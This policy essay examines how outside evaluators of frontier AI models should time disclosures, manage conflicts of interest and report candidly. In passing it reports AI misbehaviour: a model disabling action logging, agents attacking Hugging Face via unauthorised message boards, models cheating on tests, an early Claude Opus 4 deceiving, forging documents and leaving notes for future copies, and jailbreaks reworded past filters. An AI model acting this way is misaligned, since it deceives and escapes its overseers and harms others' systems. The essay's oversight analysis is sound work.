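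The tester can share the conclusion and keep the method secret, since the prompts and the model's answers would mainly help attackers. The conclusion would help hospitals, public health agencies and companies that make DNA to order, which may need to prepare. They should hear it as soon as the tester and the developer have checked it, and the public should hear it no later than the day outsiders can use the model. Transluce's policy has an exception for information like the prompts and answers, including details that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and lets Transluce tell the developer more than it tells the public.

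Some details should go only to governments and the developer. For cyber findings, this restriction can usually end once vendors patch the software the model learned to attack. A method for making a pathogen stays dangerous, so there may never be a good time to publish it. But the public can still learn that a tester sent a report to an agency and when. Otherwise officials could keep a warning quiet for their own reasons, as the National Security Agency did with its Windows flaw.

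### Misbehaviour in training or internal use

An embedded evaluator might find that a model still in training has switched off the software that records its actions. Publishing this could show an attacker where the company's monitoring is weak, which justifies waiting until the company fixes the weakness. After that, publication mainly threatens the company's reputation and perhaps its trade secrets, and redaction can protect the secrets.

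Delay could harm far more people. Employees may keep giving the model sensitive work, and its agents may reach other organisations' systems, as they did in the summer of 2026. Other developers may be training their models in a similar way without knowing what to look for. The embargo should therefore end when the company has closed the gap, or after a few weeks if it hasn't. Any organisation the model has attacked needs to know immediately.

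Contracts often tie publication to the model's release, as in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts and the terms of Transluce's pilot. The release date is a poor deadline for findings about models, because a model may cause harm inside the company months before release, and some models are never released.

The company also controls the release date. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) quotes Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as saying that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Those delays may have been wise, but if testers can publish only after release, postponing a model because it is dangerous also postpones the warning to the public.

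It isn't always clear what counts as a release, either. According to mtslive's *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had approved. The 2025 wording refers to release "to the general public", so findings about such a model would stay confidential while selected companies were already using it.

### A claim the evidence does not support

Sometimes a tester finds that the company is wrong. For example, a company might say that its monitoring would catch a model sabotaging its work, when its own tests covered only a few easy cases. Publishing this finding gives attackers little help unless the report describes the gaps in detail. But it could unfairly damage the company if the tester has misread the evidence, so the company needs time to check the draft. METR gave four companies a week before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report*, which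 seems long enough to catch most factual errors. The embargo should end after that check, whether or not the company agrees with the conclusion.

Delaying a correction harms everyone who relies on the claim, including customers, legislators and the company's own board. Corrections can take months. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. In the second, it found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of that time may have gone into the reviews, so a shorter embargo might not have helped much. Giving evaluators the claim and its evidence before the company publishes would help more.

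A company may reply that confidential data prove the evaluator wrong. Cattell and colleagues suggest that an independent panel examine the data and decide who is right. This would keep the data secret while preventing the company from winning the dispute merely by citing them.

### How much time testers have had

Embargoes matter only if testers have had time to find something. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week for safety checks on a forthcoming OpenAI model, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. People who tested GPT-4 had about six months, and one of them told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

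METR made a similar complaint that month about two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time with them than with the earlier o1, and that METR expected more work would have produced higher scores. METR still found that o3 often cheated on tests to raise its score, and Apollo Research found deceptive behaviour in both models. So a short test can catch frequent behaviour, but it may miss rare behaviour and underestimate what the model can do.

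In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch. This doesn't contradict METR, because OpenAI did not say how many days the testers had with each. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025. OpenAI released the model six days later, which also left little time to act on any serious problem.

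The November 2026 agreements allow much more time, giving Apollo Research four months and Transluce six weeks. But both are studying how OpenAI trains and tests its models, rather than checking one model before its launch. METR still does launch checks, including on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In April, the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards before OpenAI released the model. Evaluators have gained time for some important questions, but there is little sign that they get more time before a launch.

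### When several companies share a flaw

In 2023 researchers found strings of odd characters that made openly available models ignore their safeguards. Many of these strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. A tester who reports such a flaw to only one company leaves the other companies' users exposed.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. The finder has to contact each company separately, often through forms with different questions. Only CERT/CC's form and one of Google's include a question about whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, which anyone coordinating an embargo needs to know.

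FLARE-AI, the researchers' own reporting system, can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres whose members subscribe to reports on the subjects that concern them. For example, Meta might receive every report about Llama 3.3, and a government agency might receive every report about cybersecurity. Both approaches would help the right people learn about a flaw, but someone still has to choose a common publication date.

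OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work in 2026 on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Before publication, PHP's maintainers led the repairs while security companies prepared protections for their customers. A company called Calif had found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz found it independently. Such independent discovery is one more reason to keep even a well-run embargo short, since attackers could find the same flaw.

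*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI turned that experience into a five-stage plan in which the maintainers decide who learns first. This plan would work badly for a flaw shared by rival AI models, because the first developer to hear about it could fix its own model and benefit while its competitors didn't know. A neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC should tell all the affected developers on the same day and set one disclosure deadline that no company could extend by itself. The coordinator would also have to tell the companies that host models with downloadable weights, since they can add filters even when the original developer can't change the copies.

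### What the 2026 agreements say about delay

OpenAI can ask its four embedded assessors to delay publication. The protocols OpenAI announced cover "publication and responsible disclosure periods", so OpenAI and the assessors have apparently discussed how long a delay should last. But neither the terms Transluce published nor Apollo Research's summary of its own terms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, gives a maximum number of days. Transluce could presumably use its right of appeal to the Safety and Security Committee if it disagreed with OpenAI about timing.

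The reported terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic concern redaction, not delay, but a redaction can also delay a finding. This would happen if Anthropic removed a passage about an unreleased model and let METR publish it after the launch.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations requires evaluators to have a disclosure policy, but a contract can override it. Transluce says a non-disclosure agreement may override its usual practices, although it will try to follow their spirit. Its 60-day limit therefore protects the public best when Transluce tests a model without the developer's help. The EU's Code of Practice has a clearer limit, normally 30 business days, but only for evaluators who qualify for its protection.

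Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline for other companies to fix software flaws that Anthropic reports to them, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, and does not cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Software is easier to repair than a model, which explains part of the difference between these deadlines and the terms for evaluators, but not why an evaluator's contract should have no final date at all.

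### One finding under two rules

In an invented example, a tester finds a jailbreak three weeks before a new model's planned release that makes the model write working attacks on hospital networks. One rule would let the tester publish after 45 days, while the other would make the tester wait until the company finishes its review, which has no time limit.

| Day | Fixed 45-day deadline | Open-ended company review |
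|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tester reports the jailbreak | Tester reports the jailbreak |
| 10 | Company adds a filter | Company adds a filter |
| 14 | Tester gets past it by rewording the request | Tester gets past it by rewording the request |
| 21 | Company releases the model anyway | Company releases the model anyway |
| 45 | Tester publishes the conclusion but not the prompts | Company is still reviewing the draft |
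| 80 | A second filter works; tester publishes the details | A second filter works; company asks for time to check it |
| 120 | | Company replaces the model and approves the report |

The public learns about the problem 24 days after the release with the deadline, and 99 days after it with open-ended review. By day 99, the company can truthfully say the report concerns an old model. The example assumes the company works equally fast under both rules. If a deadline made it work faster, the difference for hospitals would be larger.

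Under either rule, nobody is warned before the release. A better rule would let the tester publish the conclusion after 45 days or on the day of release, whichever came first. The company could avoid the bad publicity by postponing the release until its filter worked, which would also be the safest choice. If the company never released the model but kept using it internally, the tester could still publish after 45 days.

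### Objections to fixed deadlines

One objection is that a deadline doesn't help a company fix a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to every jailbreak, for example, and when the tester publishes at the deadline, attackers learn that a weakness exists, even if the tester leaves out the prompts. If the company is really trying to fix a severe flaw, a short extension may be safer, and someone other than the company should decide whether to grant it.

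A company facing a deadline may also choose the quickest repair over the best one. It can block the tester's prompts in a day, while retraining the model might take months. Retesting would expose a superficial repair, but only if the tester still has access and funding.

The tester and the company may not even agree that there is a flaw. A tester who reports ten biased answers may have left out ten thousand fair ones. Cattell and colleagues would let the company reject such a report on statistical grounds or ask for more data. That is reasonable, but if each request reset the deadline, a company could delay publication just by asking questions. The deadline should still run from the first report that contains enough evidence for the company to investigate.

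A single deadline can't suit every finding. Forty-five days may be too short to retrain a model and is far too long to leave a false safety claim uncorrected. Transluce sets no general deadline for what it calls behavioural flaws, such as manipulation or flattery. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect people or only stop them from choosing a safer product. These questions are sensible, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may answer them in the developer's favour. This bias would be easier to see if evaluators set a date for each finding when they reported it and publicly explained any later change.

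## Payment, staff ties and the choice of evaluator

Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient even if nobody pays them. They may also depend on fees or free computing from the company whose model they test, do other business with it, own its shares, or have friends on its staff. These conflicts need different remedies. A public fund could replace the company's fees but wouldn't stop an evaluator from being lenient toward a former colleague who works there.

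A company that chooses its own evaluator can also distort the results without anyone being dishonest. Suppose three evaluators study the same evidence and put the chance that a model will sabotage its developer's work at 1%, 5% and 20%. The methods are so unsettled that all three may be sincere. If the company knows roughly how strict each one is and hires the least strict, the public hears only the lowest estimate.

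In October 2026 Anthropic published its own criteria for independence, which say that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. The evaluators Anthropic has chosen meet these criteria to different degrees.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluators. It is paying Accenture directly because, as Stanciuc reported, the pooled or government funding it would prefer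 doesn't exist yet.

Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the people at Faculty who write the reports may see Anthropic as their most important client. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, which approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent.

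Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a bigger conflict of interest than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic said they would both invest in a centre inside Accenture to design new products based on Claude. Accenture also planned to train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude to clients, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). By September 2026 Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found that Claude's safeguards were poor, Accenture's consultants would have to explain the finding to clients who had bought Claude on their advice.

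Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but also gives it a second reason to want businesses to trust frontier models.

An accounting firm in this position could not audit Anthropic's accounts. US rules generally bar auditors from having direct business relationships with the companies they audit, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron collapsed, limits the other services auditors can sell to those companies. Accenture presumably wouldn't count as the financially independent evaluator that Anthropic wants the law to require.

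### Free access and repeat work

METR takes no payment, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and tokens. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them could slow METR's other work too. They can be worth a lot. The free credits stolen from METR in 2026 were worth $600,000.

Refusing payment doesn't guarantee an evaluator control over its own text. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary. METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. Four days before it posted this summary on its own site, METR published a much more detailed assessment of Anthropic under terms that let the company redact information but not veto the report.

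METR also expects to work with Anthropic again. In their October review of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they expected different terms to govern "future engagements". Any organisation that studies a handful of companies will need to return to them, and that need can affect what it tells readers, as METR admitted about its *Frontier Risk Report*.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The project uses Goodfire's software, so a successful assessment could win the company more business. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, gained a financial interest in Goodfire when it took part in a $50 million funding round in 2025. Goodfire might therefore have reasons both to please OpenAI and to be harsh on it.

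### The FrontierMath disclosure

A contract can also stop an evaluator from publicly disclosing a conflict of interest. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of that announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who had written them didn't know it was involved.

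Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership earlier, and accepted that it should have negotiated harder for permission. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. OpenAI's funding didn't stop Epoch AI from publishing an unflattering result in April 2025, when it tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. This was much lower than OpenAI's figure, possibly because the two tests used different versions of the model, amounts of computing power and sets of problems.

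Still, readers of the original 25% score needed to know that the company announcing it had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. The late disclosure made people suspicious of a result that may well have been honest. An evaluator can avoid this by insisting, before it starts work, on the right to name its funders and say what they can see.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Four days after Amodei proposed embedding evaluators such as METR, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges objected to METR's small size, its lack of any power that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and its social and financial ties.

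Gyges considers the social ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants. People would normally see a conflict of interest if an accountant had lived with or dated someone they were auditing, and similar ties between the managers of the two organisations would matter too.

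The financial argument is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR seems to have mostly cut this tie, but it recently received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

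The argument about social ties is more convincing because it doesn't require anyone to have planned anything. A METR employee judging whether an engineer's explanation is believable may, without noticing, give a friend more credit than a stranger.

The best reply to Gyges is that METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. If METR existed only to make Anthropic look good, it would have had little reason to publish that finding.

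One disagreement can't show that METR's ties never soften its conclusions, and Anthropic's redactions kept readers from checking most of the reasoning in the accompanying assessment. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Friendships could do the most damage when evidence is both ambiguous and secret, because readers then have to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

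A better long-term answer is to publish the evidence, as Cotra has urged for other reasons, so that nobody has to rely on "opaque judgment". METR's social ties would matter much less if researchers with no friends at Anthropic could read the same evidence.

METR's defenders can also argue that it would be hard to replace. Many of the people who know how to look for deception in a frontier model learned at AI companies or from people who worked there. Applying the accountants' rules strictly would exclude many of them, and might leave the work to people who have fewer friends at Anthropic but know less about what to look for. Accenture has much stronger commercial ties to Anthropic than METR does, though its social ties may be weaker.

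METR should not be the only outside check on Anthropic, but its findings are still worth having. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could do this without any developer's permission.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

No one has tested whether AI evaluators become more candid when someone other than the developer chooses and pays them. Economists have tested the same idea with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

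From 1996, a court order required Gujarat's more polluting plants to hire auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, but the plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently saved money by skipping some measurements.

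The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
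- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limits.

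The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants they hadn't chosen and that weren't paying them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much the readings normally vary). The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's behavior. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where emissions were more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they were slightly above it.

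Duflo and colleagues introduced all parts of the new system together, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy started to affect pay, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They also argue that the parts support each other. Back-checks would have less effect on an auditor who still wanted a reputation for leniency to attract clients, and without checks an auditor could keep a higher fee and invent the readings as before.

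Duflo and colleagues also cite evidence from credit ratings, where companies usually pay the agency that rates their debt. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid this way with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The 80% figure shouldn't be applied to AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors made up data, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this. AI evaluators are more likely to give a company the benefit of the doubt, which repeating a measurement would not reveal.

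### What a small field could copy

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy, because it works with any number of evaluators. The fund would have to cover computing as well as salaries. If it bought METR's tokens at the normal price, for example, no developer could put pressure on METR by withdrawing free ones. But evaluators would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, because only a model's developer can provide it.

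Back-checks could work even with only two or three qualified organisations. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests, or reread a sample of the logs behind its conclusions. Gujarat's back-checkers came from colleges that could not compete for the same audits. The UK AI Security Institute or a university laboratory could back-check AI evaluations.

These checks work well for factual questions, such as whether a repeated test gives the same score or how many alerts nobody opened. They work much less well for estimates of risk, because two careful people can disagree. Bonuses for accuracy should therefore be limited to factual questions. If they also covered risk estimates, evaluators would have a financial reason to copy the checker's opinion.

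Random assignment would be the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while AI has only a handful of experienced evaluators, and they specialise, so SecureBio can't replace Apollo Research in a study of scheming. But an outside body could choose the evaluator, even if only one or two were suitable, and appoint it for a fixed term so that the company couldn't dismiss it over an unfavourable report.

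The appointment should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn how a client works, as it would with a frontier developer. They also think having few auditors can help, because each has a more valuable reputation to protect, but warn that this has not been enough to keep reports reliable in the United States.

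Even honest reports might not change how AI companies behave. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the factories that reduced their pollution were those at greatest risk of punishment. No American regulator has clear authority to punish an AI developer for monitoring that an evaluator found inadequate.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Conflict it reduces | Conflicts that remain |
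|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | Dependence on the company's fees and free tokens | Need for access, other business, friendships |
| Assignment by a third party | The company's choice of a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator's hope of being rehired | Other business and friendships, unless the third party screens for them |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job at the company | Existing friendships, funding |
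| Disclosure of interests | None directly, but readers can take the conflict into account | All of them |

A pool of developers' money for paying evaluators works only if companies can't easily leave it. There are so few frontier developers that each would provide a large share of the money, and one that disliked a report could threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The board that oversees American auditors gets most of its money from fees that listed companies have to pay. Governments could also pay evaluators directly, but then politicians could threaten to cut the evaluators' budget.

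Having a third party assign evaluators addresses the most serious problem, because a company that can't choose its evaluator can't reward leniency with more work. This would need a law or a binding agreement, since a company could otherwise refuse to admit the evaluator. The third party should also reject evaluators that have other business with the company, as Accenture does with Anthropic, because assigning them would achieve little.

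Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an evaluator and a company it has assessed. In the United States, an accounting firm generally can't audit a company that has hired someone from the firm's audit team into a top financial job within the past year. A similar rule would help in AI, where some researchers already worry that criticising a company will hurt their chances of working there. But AI companies pay much more than nonprofits, and talented people might not join an evaluator if doing so closed off those jobs. Paying them during the waiting period would reduce this problem.

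If the same rule applied to people who leave AI companies to become evaluators, the field would lose some of its expertise. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. A more sensible rule would keep former employees away from their old teams' work for a year or two and make them sell any shares in companies they assess.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the only one that evaluators could adopt immediately. It should help critics find problems, and METR's own disclosures gave Gyges some of the best evidence against METR. A fuller statement would include the market value of free tokens, any other contracts with the company, and the number of people on the project who used to work there or have close friends or relatives on its staff.

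However, disclosure can backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing didn't discount their advice enough to compensate. Disclosure should therefore support the other remedies and not replace them.

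Companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. This would help protect trade secrets but make evaluators more dependent on a single developer. If the ban covered whole organisations, an evaluator could lose all its inside access by offending one company. Without the ban, an evaluator working at four companies could offend one and still have access to the other three. Developers could get most of the protection by applying the ban to individuals instead, with separate teams for each company and a waiting period before anyone moves between teams.

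## How candid the published evaluations have been

Fees, friendships and the hope of more work give evaluators reasons to be lenient, but don't prove that any evaluator has been. The best available evidence is what evaluators have published. Evaluators are candid if they publish what they concluded, state it about as strongly as they would in private, and tell readers what they left out.

### What would count as evidence

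Five kinds of evidence can help to judge this:

- Adverse findings in print. Each one got past whatever review the company carried out. Advice that could stop a release counts for more than a complaint about a survey, because the company had more reason to suppress it.
- Findings that contradict the company's own claims. An evaluator could list many problems that the company had already admitted without showing any independence.
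- Testers' accounts of pressure, including pressure that they put on themselves.
- Tests of the same model by people who didn't need the company's help. If these were regularly harsher, readers would have reason to distrust the others.
- Later incidents. If a model causes serious harm soon after a favourable evaluation, the testers either missed the danger or played it down.

All seven of the main evaluations discussed below contain criticism, so companies do not suppress every unwelcome finding. But outsiders to the contracts cannot count the reports that companies have suppressed, because a veto or a silent exit need not leave any public trace. Nor can they estimate the number from the published evaluations, since readers would see the same seven whether companies had suppressed no reports or seven harsher ones.

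### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming. It told the model to pursue a goal at any cost and put that goal in conflict with what the developers wanted. The model deceived people so often that Apollo advised Anthropic against using or releasing that version. In some tests the model forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

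That May, Anthropic published the advice in the system card for the finished model. The company explained that the early version had been far too ready to obey harmful instructions, and that later training had largely fixed this. Anthropic wrote the system card itself, so it could have described the tests in milder terms or left out the advice. None of the later evaluations discussed here recommended against using a model.

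The advice was less damaging to publish than it sounds, because it concerned a version that Anthropic had already replaced. Publishing a recommendation against the finished model would have tested the company's openness much more. The claim that the released version behaved better also rested mainly on Anthropic's own tests.

Evaluators could not freely discuss the early version with each other either. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions that Anthropic gave METR permission to talk to Apollo about what it had seen. METR got this permission around the time it began its review in August, three months after the model's release.

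### METR's checklist for GPT-5

METR evaluated GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a little over two hours, and concluded that catastrophic risk from the model was unlikely. According to its progress report for that summer, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but also found many cases of cheating.

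METR also tried a new method, which it calls an assurance checklist, in which it listed the assumptions its conclusions depended on and asked OpenAI to confirm each one. In the version it later gave Anthropic, METR asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, whether training had penalised the model for writing about deception, and whether staff knew anything else that an evaluator would consider essential. To mislead an evaluator who uses a checklist, a company would have to make a specific false statement rather than just leave something out.

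OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in its results. But those answers are only as reliable as OpenAI's knowledge of its own training, and Anthropic's first answers to a similar checklist contained a mistake.

METR's report on GPT-5 disclosed in a note on independence that METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. At the time, no other report on METR's website had needed such approval. OpenAI let METR publish the note, so readers who saw it could discount the reassuring parts of the report. But although GPT-5's cheating was embarrassing, the report's main conclusion supported the release, so the evaluation did little to test how OpenAI would use its veto.

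### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reviews of a company's risk report are a better test of candour, because the evaluator has to judge the company's argument in public. METR began the first such review on 20 August 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, partly because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.

METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of the argument was overconfident. A model might learn in training to keep quiet about bad intentions without writing down a plan to do so. It might also recognise a test without mentioning it, which would weaken the tests Anthropic relied on. METR discounted these possibilities mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had not behaved that way, but that reasoning will get weaker as models improve.

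The most useful exchange took place before publication. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic apparently didn't know enough about its own training until an outsider asked, and there is no sign that its first answer was dishonest. METR was able to publish that the answer had changed.

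To check Anthropic's other answers, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. When it released the review, METR said its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game them.

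An earlier draft of METR's review of Anthropic's argument listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, after Anthropic fixed some of the original problems and METR added a few new ones. This is how a review should work, but someone who reads only the final version will think better of Anthropic's original argument than METR did.

Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text under their non-disclosure agreement. It made no changes, and METR wrote that the process had not altered its conclusions, takeaways or tone.

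METR next reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might miss problems, since METR knew of some minor misbehaviour they had not caught and suspected that there was more. METR relied partly on its own evidence, which included measurements of the model's abilities and preliminary results from several unreleased tests (METR, 2026).

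METR admitted that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's objections are therefore more useful than its final agreement for judging whether that decision was justified.

METR went further in May in its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report. The report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it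 could do all of it.

METR judged that the risk report on Opus 4.6 did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough to pose a greater risk, as did the lack of public accounts of it automating a major field.

METR published two versions of this review and recommended the original, which judged the report as Anthropic had first sent it. METR expected Anthropic to change the public text along the lines covered in the updated version. Publishing the original solves the problem with the 2025 review, because readers can see how good the argument was before METR helped to improve it.

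Some of METR's other publications about Anthropic are less thorough. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on a questionnaire, one interview and scores on 212 benchmarks, all supplied by Anthropic. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the text. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues called their review of another risk report "relatively lightweight" because they had based it only on Anthropic's internal version. METR disclosed these limits, but a customer who hears only that METR has reviewed a model could easily assume the review was more rigorous.

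### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

On 28 July 2026 METR published a list of questions that outsiders should try to answer after an AI agent misbehaves seriously. The next day METR and OpenAI agreed that METR would work with Redwood Research to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain how the agreement limited their work. It covered six questions similar to ones on METR's list and a seventh, requested by OpenAI, about whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. It left out three subjects on METR's list: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards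 and of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI also chose the dates. The investigators could look at events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they saw came from 7 July or later. By OpenAI's own account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. OpenAI had a sensible reason for the end date, since the last serious attack on Hugging Face happened that day. But a company can keep findings out of a report by limiting what investigators may examine, and the choice of questions and dates probably shaped this report more than the redactions did.

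Within those limits OpenAI was generous. The investigators had expected two days on site and got six. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200, including some they had already seen. They estimated that they ended up with slightly over 90% of the relevant activity on the main message board. They also talked in some depth to nine researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI would probably not have supplied the second set of transcripts if it had wanted to hide the scale of the incident.

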